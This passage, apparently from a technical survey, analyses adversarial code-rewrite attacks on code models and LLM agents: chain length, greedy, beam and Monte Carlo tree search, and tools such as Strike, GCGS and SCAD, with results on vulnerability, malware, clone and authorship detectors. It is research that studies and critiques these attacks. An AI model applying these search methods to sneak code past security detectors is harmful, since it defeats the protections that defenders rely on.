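| 2 | 64 | 20 hours |
| 3 | 512 | 7 days |
| 4 | 4,096 | 54 days |
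| 5 | 32,768 | 432 days |

Choosing names at random would remove the gradient step and cut the last figure to about 160 days. If the order of the eight rewrites never mattered, the attacker would need to try only the 792 combinations counted earlier. That would take about ten days, though this again ignores the choice of site.

At length two, trying all 64 pairs would have taken less than a day per model and allowed a comparison between one rewrite and two without sampling. It would also have shown how close ten random pairs come to the worst of the 64, which is a better test of saturation than increasing the sample from 10 to 50 out of 32,768 chains.

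### One rewrite against several on language models

Recent experiments mostly test language models working as agents, which search a codebase, run commands and take many steps before answering. Researchers seem to assume that single rewrites are weak. *EditLord* (2025), which presents a method for automated code editing, reports that single changes such as renaming or removing comments rarely altered the output much, so it applies them all together. It gives no figures for the single changes.

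The study most similar to the 2020 experiment is *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, by Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026). For each variant of a Python repository, they drew three rewrites at random from a catalogue of 14 and applied each at 70% of its possible sites in the chosen files. Agents then tried to fix a real bug. The study covered 54 bugs, four models (including Claude Opus 4.5) and two *scaffolds*, the software through which a model acts as an agent. Over 17,280 runs, the share of bugs fixed fell by 2.1 percentage points on average. The largest drop among the 16 configurations was 6.7 points, and six of the drops were statistically significant.

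These drops can't be compared directly with the much larger ones of 2020, because Mahmud and colleagues average over all the variants they draw, whereas the older attack keeps the worst of ten. Keeping the worst of ten would be misleading for agents, whose results vary from run to run. An agent that fixes a bug 80% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, even if the code is unchanged. Identifying which variants are harder requires running each one repeatedly. The researchers also propose testing each rewrite separately but haven't done so, which leaves open whether three rewrites have a larger effect than one.

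Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Capture the Flags*. Their agents attempted security puzzles that required recovering a hidden string from a Python program. The researchers inserted useless loops, conditionals, functions or comments into 16 puzzles, and then all four kinds together. They capped the number of insertions so that the combined version stayed about as long as the others. Thirteen model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, together made 1,040 attempts at each version.

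| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Comments | 97.0% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% |
| Functions | 94.3% |
| Loops | 88.5% |
| All four | 64.0% |
| Renaming, then all four | 55.7% |

If the four insertions did their harm independently, their individual results would predict a score of about 82% for the combination. The actual score is 18 points lower. The programs were of similar length, so the amount of added code is unlikely to explain the gap. Later insertions could land inside earlier ones, for example a function inside a dead loop, which may make the useless parts harder to recognise. Renaming also did more harm in combination. It lowered the score by 0.7 points when applied to the original puzzles and by 8.3 when combined with the four insertions.

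The agents were mostly slowed down rather than fooled. Across the whole study, which also included much heavier obfuscation, 97.9% of failures came from hitting a 200,000-token limit, and the combined version nearly doubled the number of tool calls. A larger token budget might close part of the gap.

Mixing many kinds of rewrites can hurt a detector much more than repeating one kind. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), Xu, Deng and colleagues applied 51 rewrites to programs from three clone-detection datasets, without using the model's answers to choose them. Four of the 14 detectors they tested are models prompted with the two programs. On solutions to Google Code Jam contests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stayed close to its original F1 when the researchers applied a single kind of insertion or expansion up to four times at each site, but its F1 fell from 98.5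 to 57.6 when they applied all 51 rewrites together. On the same dataset, GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.2 points under a selection of 11 rewrites and 27.2 under all 51.

This doesn't isolate chain length, because the full set adds new kinds of rewrite as well as more edits. On a dataset of C programs, all 51 together lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by only 2 points. For the older, specially trained detectors, the number of edits is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Inserting useless computations and inserting dead branches each produced about 118 edits per program after four rounds and made the code 4.35 times as long, but the median loss was 70 points for the computations and 48 for the branches.

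*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), by Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, tests the newest models. In this paper, the defender rewrites the code to stop an attacker's agent from finding a known vulnerability. The rewrites imitate changes that developers make, and a language model applies them across a whole C or C++ codebase. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent produced an input that triggered the vulnerability.

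| Agent | Rewrites | Original code | Each rewrite alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shared helper functions, return-value checks | 63.3% | 33.3%, 36.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shared helper functions, moving fixed computations out of loops | 63.3% | 33.3%, 33.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All three of the above | 63.3% | 33.3%, 36.7%, 33.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Removing comments, renaming, dead code | 63.3% | 53.3%, 30.0%, 46.7% | 33.3% |
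| Claude Opus 5 | Locks on shared data, templates | 26.7% | 30.0%, 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Locks on shared data, templates | 16.7% | 26.7%, 13.3% | 10.0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average success rate under the three developer-style rewrites fell from 34.4% with one to 26.7% with two and 20.0% with three. The first rewrite caused most of the drop, much as in 2020. But removing comments, renaming and adding dead code together lowered the rate no more than renaming alone.

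The samples are small. The rates are consistent with ten tasks run three times each, which would make the gap between the best single rewrite and the triple four runs out of thirty. Cost is the obvious obstacle to larger samples. At the study's default budget of two dollars per attempt, trying 32,768 chains once each on a single program could cost $65,536.

In the two Claude rows, adding only locks made the vulnerability easier to find, yet combining locks with templates worked better than templates alone, by two runs for Opus 5 and one for Sonnet 5. If that small difference is real, an attacker who wanted to shorten the search by testing each rewrite separately and discarding the ones that didn't help would never have tried the pair.

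## Greedy search, one rewrite at a time

Many attacks avoid trying whole chains by building one chain step by step and keeping whatever works best at each step. This is *greedy search*, and its basic loop is short:

1. Run the victim model on the original program and record the score.
2. List every rewrite that fits the current program and run the model on each result.
3. If any result makes the model answer wrongly, stop.
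4. Otherwise, keep the result with the lowest score and return to step 2. If no result lowers the score, give up.

With $m$ candidates at each step, building a chain of length $k$ greedily takes about $km$ queries, while trying every chain takes $m^k$. For chains of five, that means 40 queries instead of 32,768 with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' eight rewrites, and 180 instead of about 60 million with Quiring and colleagues' 36. Greedy search still takes too many queries when rewrites have holes. With 105,001 options per step, five steps take 525,005 queries for a single program, so practical attacks also have to shorten the list of candidates.

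The saving is largest when each query is expensive. With the 21 developer-style rewrites that Zhu and colleagues tested, three runs per variant and two dollars per run, a greedy search for a chain of five different rewrites would cost at most $570 per program. However, three runs allow only four possible success rates, which makes for a very coarse score when choosing between 21 candidates.

### One search that works and one that fails

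Suppose a model correctly predicts, with 90% confidence, that `countAbove` is free of vulnerabilities. The attacker can apply the four structural rewrites shown earlier. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the loop | **0.70** | | |
| Invert the condition | 0.81 | **0.58** | |
| Swap `count` and `n` | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Insert `spare` | 0.88 | 0.69 | **0.47** |
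| Swap `n` and `i` | not possible | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The search converts the loop, then inverts the condition, then inserts the dead variable, at which point the model's answer changes. This takes 12 queries, including the one for the original program. Because the search lists the candidates again at each step, it also considers swapping `n` and `i`, which loop conversion makes possible.

Now suppose that converting the loop and inverting the condition each leave the score at 0.90, but together lower it to 0.30. Swapping `count` and `n` gives 0.86, so the search keeps that rewrite. Inserting `spare` then gives 0.84. Neither of the remaining rewrites lowers the score further on its own, so the search stops, although a chain of just those two would have worked.

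The obvious fix is to test pairs of rewrites, but this takes many more queries. For the program with 45 sites in CloneGen's example, testing single rewrites would take 45 queries, pairs 990, and triples 14,190. Accepting a rewrite that leaves the score unchanged also helps, but a program with many sites may have dozens of such rewrites, with no way to tell which belong to a successful pair.

### Keeping five programs instead of one

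*Beam search* is a greedy search that keeps several programs at each step. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) used it to try to make clone detectors classify a Python program and its rewritten version as unrelated. At each step, the search applies every available rewrite to each of five programs, discards results that fail the program's unit tests, and keeps the five that the detector rates as most different from the original.

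Testing one candidate takes about 0.04 seconds, so a step with four rewrites and five programs takes 0.8 seconds, and 50 steps take 40 seconds. Search time grows in proportion to chain length, as in the basic loop, but is five times as long.

A beam of five would find the pair in the second example because it would keep all four single rewrites after the first step. With 20 rewrites, it would drop 15 at that step, probably including one that does nothing by itself.

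The choice of rewrites made a large difference in these experiments. After ten steps against CodeBERT, the average distance between original and rewritten programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.533 with 20 implementations of four familiar rewrites, such as renaming and loop conversion, and 0.947 with 20 new kinds of rewrite designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both searches used the same beam, number of steps and number of available rewrites, so the gain came from the rewrites. Many of the new ones are elaborate and produce code that few programmers would write, for example by replacing ordinary control flow with a queue of deferred operations.

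### Greedy Cayley Graph Search

The basic loop retests the remaining candidates after every step. *XOXO* introduces Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS), which takes less computation. It scores rewrites on the original program, then combines them in order of score.

The name comes from picturing chains as paths through an infinite tree. The root is the original program, each edge applies or undoes one rewrite, and each node represents the chain that leads to it. This tree is the *Cayley graph* of a free group. Unlike Wang and colleagues' graph, whose nodes are programs, this tree has separate nodes for the same two renamings applied in different orders.

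GCGS explores the tree in two phases:

1. Take a random sample of rewrites, apply each one separately to the original program, and record the model's confidence. Stop if one of them causes an error.
2. Start again from the original program and add the sampled rewrites one by one, beginning with the one that gave the lowest confidence. Skip any that conflict with those already applied, and query the model after each addition.

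If the second phase fails, the algorithm draws another sample, keeps the earlier scores, and repeats until it runs out of queries. With 45 candidates, reaching a chain of five rewrites takes about 50 queries, while the basic loop would take 215 if it used each site once.

This shortcut relies on an assumption that the paper calls *confidence monotonicity*. Let $\alpha(c)$ be the model's confidence on code $c$, and let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be two rewrites that each lower it. The assumption is that

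$$\alpha(g_i g_j(c)) \le \min\bigl(\alpha(g_i(c)),\ \alpha(g_j(c))\bigr).$$

If one rewrite lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 and another lowers it to 0.75, the two together should lower it to 0.75 or less. This assumption is weaker than assuming that the effects add up, since it doesn't specify how much further the confidence falls. It also doesn't cover rewrites that have no effect alone.

To test it, the researchers sampled pairs of rewrites that each lowered confidence and compared the lower of the two individual scores with the pair's score. One-sided t-tests on two code-generation datasets and several open models gave p-values below $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$, which is strong evidence that pairs lower confidence further on average. But with enough pairs, even a small average drop gives a tiny p-value, so the inequality could still fail for many individual pairs. The share of pairs that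 violate it would be more useful to an attacker.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers implemented only renaming, of functions, parameters, variables and class members. They chose it because it offers more options than control-flow changes and lets them control the size of each edit. The tree could also represent structural rewrites, but they did not test the assumption on those, and it may hold less well there. Renaming one variable leaves the sites for renaming the others intact, but a structural rewrite can create or remove sites, so a score measured on the original program may be out of date.

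Stacking renamings in the second phase raised the attack success rate by between 2.4 and 8.8 percentage points over a search that ran only the first phase and so tried only single renamings. It also slightly reduced the average number of queries. The comparison covered six open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek Coder 33B, which were asked to solve Python problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark. The search made its renamings in code supplied alongside each problem. Successful attacks changed about two names on average. Most of the errors therefore needed only one renaming, and these results provide little evidence about long chains.

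GCGS can also learn in advance which new names tend to work. For vulnerability detection with CodeT5+, this *warm-up* cut the average number of queries per program from 177 to 46 and raised the success rate from 97.8% to 99.9%. But the warm-up took about 1.66 million queries, so it would save queries overall only after roughly 12,700 programs.

### Strike, step by step

Duan and colleagues built a greedy attack called Strike that does use structural rewrites. Instead of choosing from a fixed catalogue, it has a language model write new candidates for each program. A structural stage works as follows:

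1. **Split the program.** A parser marks *statement blocks*, such as declarations and function calls, and *control-structure blocks*, such as loops and conditions. Where blocks are nested, Strike keeps only the innermost ones.
2. **Generate candidates.** A language model, OpenChat-3.5 by default, receives one block at a time and returns ten rewritten versions.
3. **Filter them.** Strike removes duplicates and versions that don't parse. It then compares numerical representations of the old and new blocks and keeps the five most similar versions. None of this requires a query to the victim model.
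4. **Explore combinations.** Strike tries three candidates at a time on the victim model. If the best of them improves on the lowest score so far, it becomes the new starting point, and Strike applies further block rewrites to it.

In the exploration step, Strike tests candidates in batches of three (a *width* of 3) and reduces the width by one after two batches in a row without an improvement (a *patience* of 2). The stage ends when two batches of one fail in a row, which means 12 unsuccessful candidates in a row (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1). Any improvement resets the width to three. Strike can take a step after three queries, while the basic loop would test every candidate first, but Strike risks missing a better candidate further down the list.

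The filter and the splitting rule both narrow the search. The filter keeps the most similar versions, which makes the edits less conspicuous but may discard versions that would have changed the model's answer. The splitting rule keeps only innermost blocks, which excludes some ordinary rewrites. In `countAbove`, the `if` sits inside the for-loop, so Strike would rewrite the `if` but not the loop.

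### What the fixed order rules out

Strike runs this procedure three times, first to insert dead code, then to replace control structures, and then to reorder statements. Each stage starts from the best program the previous stage found. A final stage renames variables and functions. The attack ends as soon as the model makes an error.

The renaming stage is closer to the basic loop. It collects names from unrelated programs, shortlists the 30 most similar to each existing name, tests every option, and applies the best. Unlike the structural stages, it applies the best option even if the score doesn't improve, and stops only after two steps in a row without improvement. This lets it cross a short stretch where the score is flat, like the one that stopped the search in the second example.

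The order allows some useful chains, such as converting a loop and then moving the declaration that the conversion created. It rules out inserting dead code next to that new declaration, because the dead-code stage is already over. It also rules out any structural rewrite after renaming.

That last restriction excludes fewer programs than it seems to, because renaming usually commutes with structural rewrites. But it means Strike chooses every structural rewrite using scores measured with the original names. If inverting a condition helps the attack only after `count` is renamed to `size`, Strike will discard the inversion during the structural stage and never return to it. *HogVul* (2026), an attack on vulnerability detectors, instead alternates between renaming and structural edits so that each can build on the other.

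### Success rates and costs

The table shows Strike's attack success rates for all three victim models and its average number of queries per program for two of them.

| Task | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 | Queries, CodeBERT | Queries, CodeGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 42.0% | 32.5% | 32.1% | 906 | 932 |
| Vulnerability detection | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 1,505 | 1,409 |
| Summarisation | 90.0% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 155 | 241 |

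Most of the queries probably go to renaming. For clone detection, Strike sends the language model an average of 5.4 requests per program, which leaves about 27 structural candidates after filtering. Even trying many of these in several combinations would probably not take 900 queries. A single renaming step takes 240 queries for a function with eight names and 30 options for each.

The number of queries can also depend on which language model writes the candidates. When GPT-5-nano replaced OpenChat-3.5, the average for vulnerability detection on CodeGPT fell from 1,409 queries to 332, but the success rate also fell, from 98.8% to 91.5%.

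The vulnerability results look the most impressive but are the hardest to interpret. The detectors were right on only about 64% of the unmodified programs from Juliet, a suite of C test cases, so many of their correct answers may have been luck. A model that guessed afresh on every new version of a program would give at least one wrong answer within ten queries 99.9% of the time. Strike averaged 1,505 queries on CodeBERT.

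These models' predictions are not quite that random. ALERT, an older attack that only renames variables and uses fewer queries, succeeded on just 50.5% of the programs that CodeBERT had classified correctly. Strike also flipped labels in both directions, from "vulnerable" to "benign" for 99.2% of vulnerable programs and from "benign" to "vulnerable" for 98.5% of benign ones. But without a random search given the same number of queries, we can't tell how much of the 98.9% success rate is due to Strike's choices and how much to an unstable detector. A test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, has the same problem, with a success rate of 99.96% and an accuracy of 61.9% before the attack.

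Clone detection is a better test because the models were right on 96% to 97% of the original pairs. Duan and colleagues used this task, with CodeBERT, to see whether a larger search would find more errors. They varied the width from 2 to 4 and the patience from 1 to 3, and generated up to 40 candidates per block. Beyond the default settings, the success rate barely rose, while the number of queries grew two- to fourfold in some cases. But every setting kept the fixed order and the greedy choice, so some of the 58% of programs for which the search failed may still have a successful chain that this design can't reach.

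### Greedy search when the attacker sees only labels

An attacker who sees only labels has no score to guide a greedy search. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers* with SCAD, a method that runs the greedy search on a *substitute model* that the attacker trains.

SCAD's substitute predicts a program's author from counts of paths in its syntax tree. The substitute's gradient shows which counts to raise or lower to make another author more likely. For each of 37 rewrite rules, SCAD adds up the estimated effects of the count changes the rule would make. It applies the rule with the highest total and repeats until the substitute predicts the wrong author. It tries the program on the real classifier only at that point, and continues rewriting if the attempt fails. This uses very few queries to the real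 classifier, but like the gradient step that fills holes, it estimates each change separately and can miss combinations of changes.

The researchers tested SCAD against six classifiers, using C++ programs by 1,600 programmers. When the attack could succeed with any wrong author, more than 60% of the rewritten programs fooled the real classifier, typically after 5 to 20 rewrites. The rate was higher when more of the programmers in the attacker's training data were also in the classifier's. In a smaller test on 100 programs, applying random rules succeeded 12.6% of the time and applying all the rules succeeded 22.5% of the time, which suggests that choosing the right rewrites matters more than making many of them.

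Liu and colleagues also compared SCAD with Quiring and colleagues' search, which looks several rewrites ahead. When both could use the classifier's scores, SCAD misled the classifier on 90.1% of programs by 204 programmers, and the other search misled it on 88.8%. With 1,600 programmers, the figures were 80.8% and 75.3%. Looking ahead gave no visible advantage here, but 27 of SCAD's 37 rules differed at least partly from the other tool's, so the rules may explain the result as much as the search does.

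## Monte Carlo tree search over rewrites

A greedy search gets stuck when no single rewrite changes the score, which is why Quiring and colleagues look several rewrites ahead.

These flat stretches are easy to picture in one of their two victim models, a *random forest*, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote on who wrote a program. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the program's features, such as whether `while` makes up more than a certain share of its words. A rewrite that raises this share without crossing any tree's threshold leaves every vote unchanged, so the score stays the same.

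Quiring and colleagues don't report how often this happens, so they give an argument against greedy search but no measurement to support it. SCAD's similar success rates don't settle the question, because SCAD uses a gradient, which can indicate a useful change even where a random forest's score is flat.

### How the search works

*Monte Carlo tree search* became famous through AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A game of Go has too many possible continuations to examine them all, so such a program tries many partly random ones, records the outcomes in a tree of moves, and spends more time on the moves that have led to good results.

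In Quiring and colleagues' version, the root of the tree is the original program and each edge is a rewrite. Every other node is the program that results from the rewrites on the path to it. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down the tree one child at a time, until reaching a node that the search hasn't selected before or one with no children. The rule for choosing a child alternates from one iteration to the next between the highest mean score, the fewest visits and the largest spread of scores.
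2. **Simulation.** Draw a batch of random chains that start from the selected program and contain at most five rewrites each. Run the classifier on the program at the end of each chain.
3. **Expansion.** Add the rewrites in these chains to the tree as nodes. Chains that begin with the same rewrites share nodes.
4. **Backpropagation.** Follow each chain from its last node back up to the root. At every node on the way, add one to the visit count and add the chain's score to the node's list of scores.

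After a fixed number of iterations, the search keeps the rewrite that leads to the root's child with the best mean score. That child becomes the new root, and the four steps start again from there. The attack ends when the classifier predicts the wrong author, when the search reaches a fixed number of moves, or when several moves in a row bring no improvement. The limit of five rewrites applies only to the look-ahead, so a finished chain can be longer.

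The usual selection rule combines the reasons for visiting a node into one number. Qu, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *AdvSQLi*, use it in an attack on classifiers that flag malicious database queries. From a node $v$, the search moves to the child $v'$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(v')}{N(v')} + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(v)}{N(v')}},$$

where $Q$ is the sum of a node's scores, $N$ is its number of visits and $c$ is a constant. The first term is the mean score, and the second is a bonus for children that the search has rarely tried. Quiring and colleagues approximate this by taking the two considerations in turn. Their third rule, the largest spread, sends the search to rewrites that have led to both very good and very bad programs.

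### What changes when there is no opponent

Quiring and colleagues' simulations can stop after a few rewrites because a partly rewritten program is still a complete program, which the classifier can score immediately. In Go, a traditional tree search has to play each random game to the end because an unfinished game has no winner. Quiring and colleagues also draw a batch of chains at once, which lets them run the classifier on many programs in parallel.

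The method also commits to one rewrite at a time, which suits games better than attacks. An attacker has no opponent waiting for a move, so there is no need to commit early. Doing so leaves a poor first rewrite in the program unless a later one reverses it. Reversal is often possible because many of the rewrites come in opposite pairs, such as for-loop to while-loop and back.

Choosing rewrites by their mean score is also debatable. In a game, one brilliant continuation has little value if the opponent can avoid it. A classifier makes no opposing moves, so an attacker needs only one good chain. Yet averaging can rank a rewrite that leads to ten mediocre chains above one that leads to one excellent chain and nine useless ones.

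### One round on `countAbove`

Suppose again that a model has 0.90 confidence that `countAbove` is free of vulnerabilities, and that converting the loop or inverting the condition has no effect alone, but doing both lowers the confidence to 0.55. Swapping `count` and `n` lowers it by 0.04 and inserting `spare` lowers it by 0.02, whatever else the attacker has done. The model's answer changes only when all four rewrites are applied, which brings the confidence to 0.49. A greedy search would make the swap, insert `spare`, and stop at 0.84.

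The search tree starts with only the original program, so the search selects that program. It then draws three random chains. The numbers are invented, and a lower score is better.

| Chain | Score at the end |
|---|---|
| Convert the loop, invert the condition | 0.55 |
| Convert the loop, insert `spare` | 0.88 |
| Swap `count` and `n` | 0.86 |

Expansion adds four nodes. The first two chains share a loop conversion node with two children, and the swap gets its own node. Backpropagation then gives loop conversion two visits and a mean score of 0.715, the swap one visit and a score of 0.86, and the root three visits.

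The search never ran the model on the program with only the loop converted. That run would have returned 0.90, which would not have helped guide the search. Because the search scores only the end of each chain, it can pass over a series of rewrites that barely change the score.

In the second iteration, the search selects the node with the fewest visits, which is the swap. It draws three more chains from that node, which score 0.84, 0.86 and 0.84, and the swap's mean becomes 0.85. In the third iteration, the search selects the node with the largest spread in scores, which is loop conversion, with 0.55 and 0.88. Three more chains from that node score 0.86, 0.53 and 0.51, and its mean falls to 0.67.

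If the search commits after three iterations, it converts the loop. From the new root, one chain containing the other three rewrites is enough to change the model's answer.

### Random chains and the tree

Lucky draws were likely in this example because there were only four rewrites to choose from. Suppose instead that there are 36, as in Quiring and colleagues' tool, and that exactly one pair of them lowers the score. A random chain of five contains both members of that pair about 1.4% of the time, so the search needs about 70 chains on average to find it. Testing the 630 possible pairs one by one would take about 315 queries on average. Random chains need fewer queries because each chain tests up to ten pairs at once. These figures assume that every rewrite fits the program, that order doesn't matter, and that the other three rewrites in the chain don't weaken the attack.

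None of this requires a tree. Drawing random chains from the original program would find the pair just as quickly.

The tree helps when the attacker needs more rewrites and some of them already lower the score. If success takes three particular rewrites, a random chain of five contains them all about once in 850 tries. If two of them visibly lower the score, the search can find that pair in about 70 chains and continue from there. Each further chain of five has a 13% chance of containing the third rewrite, so finding it takes about eight more chains. The total is roughly 80 chains instead of 850, provided that the search returns to the pair straight away. If the score changes only when all three rewrites are in place, the tree doesn't help in this way.

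### The attack on 204 programmers

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 1,632 C++ files, which are solutions by 204 programmers to the same eight problems from the 2017 Google Code Jam programming contest. The researchers trained the classifiers on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, rotating through all eight, so the classifiers had to recognise a programmer's style on an unfamiliar problem. They also put every file into a standard layout first to remove clues from spacing and indentation.

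They rebuilt two published classifiers. One is a random forest that uses features from the program's words and syntax tree, and the other is a recurrent network that uses only the words. The table gives both classifiers' accuracy on the original files, followed by the attack success rates.

| | Random forest | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Success, any wrong author | 99.2% | 99.1% |
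| Success, chosen author, with two sample files | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Success, chosen author, without sample files | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier names any wrong author, while the *targeted* attack succeeds only if the classifier names a particular programmer. The researchers ran the targeted attack on 20 programmers, each imitating the other 19 on all eight problems, for a total of 3,040 attempts per classifier.

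The sample files give the attacker names and type definitions to copy from the target. They raised the success rate by 12.2 percentage points against the recurrent network and by 6.1 against the random forest. The larger gain against the recurrent network makes sense, because that classifier sees only words and so depends more on names that an attacker would struggle to guess. Two of the 20 programmers were harder to imitate, with low success rates against the random forest, but 68% and 79% of the other programmers could still imitate them on at least one problem.

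The targeted results are better evidence for the search than the 99% success rate of the untargeted attacks. Most successful untargeted attacks changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Against the random forest, a few small edits, such as extra `#include` lines at the top of the file, were often enough, and an attacker hardly needs to look five rewrites ahead to find those. Successful targeted attacks usually changed up to ten lines and lacked the group of very small changes seen in the untargeted attacks.

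Misleading the classifier doesn't make the programmer anonymous. The search stops at the first success, when the true author can still be a close second. In *I still know it's you!*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) distinguish misleading a classifier from anonymity, which would require several programmers to look about equally likely.

### Which rewrites the attack used

The 36 rewrites fall into five families. Quiring and colleagues left out junk code and unusual syntax so that the results would look plausible. The last two columns show how much each family contributed to successful imitations.

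| Family | Rewrites | Examples | Random forest | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | Convert a loop, move a block into a new function | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Declaration | 14 | Change `int` to `long`, move a declaration out of a loop header | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| API | 9 | Replace C++ output with `printf` | 29.9% | 19.6% |
| Template | 4 | Rename variables, add includes or type names | 38.4% | 48.0% |
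| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove braces, add a return statement | 9.2% | 4.8% |

Template rewrites are 11% of the catalogue but accounted for 38% and 48% of the contribution. Control rewrites are 14% of the catalogue and accounted for less than 10%. Much of the paper's success at imitation therefore came from names, includes and type definitions, even though the paper is a standard example of searching over structural rewrites. The figures don't separate the contribution of renaming from that of the other template rewrites.

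Quiring and colleagues write that all the rewrites are necessary to reach the reported success rates. The shares don't establish this, because a family can appear in many successful chains and still be replaceable. Finding out requires removing the family and running the search again. The test without sample files comes closest to this, but it only limits the template rewrites to common defaults, such as naming a loop counter `i`.

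Their case study is a chain of four rewrites that makes one programmer's solution look like another's:

1. Define a new type name, `td_d`, for `double` and use it throughout the program.
2. Convert the outer for-loop into a while-loop.
3. Move the declaration of the inner loop's counter out of the loop header.
4. Replace the C++ output statement with `printf`.

The target programmer tends to use while-loops and C-style output. The attack had no access to this person's solution to the problem, and the rewritten program imitates the target only loosely. The real solution counts down with `while (T--)`, whereas the rewritten program counts up and keeps one for-loop. The rewritten program only had to match the features that the classifier relies on.

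Quiring and colleagues give no scores for the intermediate programs, so this chain can't be used to test the argument against greedy search. If, say, the second rewrite left the score unchanged and the fourth lowered it sharply, the example would show why looking ahead helps. But a greedy search could have found the same chain if each rewrite raised the target's score a little.

### Searching on a stand-in

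The tree search needs the classifier's scores. Liu and colleagues criticise this as a strong assumption, since many online services return only a label. Quiring and colleagues ran one experiment without the target's scores. They split the training files into two separate sets, each with three files per programmer, and trained the target random forest on one set and a substitute on the other. The search used only the substitute's scores.

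A program that barely fools the substitute may not fool the original, so the researchers had the search continue after its first success, collect all the programs that fooled the substitute, and keep the one with the highest score on it. Of the programs that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the original. The overall success rate was 52%, which implies that the search succeeded on the substitute about 66% of the time.

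This was a targeted attack, so the 52% should be compared with the 77.3% that the search achieved with direct access to the scores. The comparison is not exact because both classifiers were trained on fewer files, which the researchers suggest made the attack harder.

### Is the tree necessary?

Quiring and colleagues don't compare their search with a random or greedy search that uses the same 36 rewrites and the same number of queries, and they don't report how many queries their search made. The results therefore show that tree search works against these classifiers, but they leave open whether random chains of up to five rewrites would have done nearly as well, as they might have for the untargeted attack.

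Qu and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but for database queries rather than ordinary programs. They compared their tree search with two variants that use the same rewrites, one combining them at random and the other working through the combinations systematically. Almost every attack fooled one of the three detectors they tested, with random search succeeding at least 97% of the time. The table averages the results for the other two detectors over two datasets and two detection thresholds.

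| Search | Average success | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 47% | 24%, 91% |
| Systematic combinations | 38% | 17%, 75% |
| Random, up to 10,000 queries | 16% | 8%, 28% |

Qu and colleagues also plotted success against the number of queries, up to 100. Tree search succeeded more often throughout, and in most cases it needed only dozens of queries to pass random search's final result. This is the best evidence here that tree-guided search can find errors that random sampling misses.

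The second row is a reason for caution, however. The systematic variant would have done at least as well as the tree search if it had tried every query that the tree search could reach. Either it stopped early or the two methods covered different sets of rewritten queries, for example because only one of them could rewrite the same part repeatedly. The random variant may have been limited in a similar way, in which case some of the gap between 16% and 47% is not due to the tree search.

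Allowing longer chains made little difference to the tree search. When the researchers doubled the maximum number of steps from 10 to 20, the search's average success rate on the same eight tests rose from 47% to 49%.

Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, found the same pattern more clearly. They used tree search to choose control-flow rewrites of compiled Windows programs, and their victim models were malware detectors. By default, the search committed to at most six rewrites and ran 40 iterations before each. The researchers then varied one setting at a time:

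- With 10 iterations per move, the success rate was noticeably lower. From 20 iterations upwards, it stayed above 97% against all three detectors.
- With a maximum of two rewrites, it was already above 97%, and allowing up to ten brought no clear gain.

A search that needs only two rewrites has a small tree to explore. The other attacks in the comparison did far worse, but they used different rewrites, so the difference can't be attributed to the search. Adding a random search with the same rewrites and a few dozen queries would have been informative.

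Ling and colleagues' results without scores also suggest that successful chains are probably common enough for random sampling to find them. When the attacker saw only labels, the success rate against the two detectors that use control-flow graphs fell by at most 1.3 points, even though the search had little to guide it. With labels alone, the means and spreads in the tree are all equal until the first success, so only the visit counts can guide the search up to that point.

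### Tree search and language models

The classifiers that Quiring and colleagues attacked in 2019 are far simpler than current language models. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether programs rewritten by the 2019 attack also mislead two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They showed each model pairs of C++ programs and asked whether the same person had written both. In 100 pairs, the same programmer had written both programs, but the attack had disguised one. In the other 100, different programmers had written the two programs, and the attack had rewritten one program to imitate the other.

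| Model and prompt | Disguised programs still recognised | Imitations accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, simple | 17 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 56.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, most detailed | 32 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, simple | 32 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, most detailed | 56 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o, most detailed, with a warning about disguises | 59 of 100 | 19 of 100 | 70.0% |

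Choi and colleagues interpret this as greater resilience than the older classifiers showed. That interpretation is generous, since guessing would give 50% on this task. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.78 on unmodified programs and 0.32 on rewritten ones, or 0.41 with the warning. The older classifiers also had a harder task, picking one programmer out of 204.

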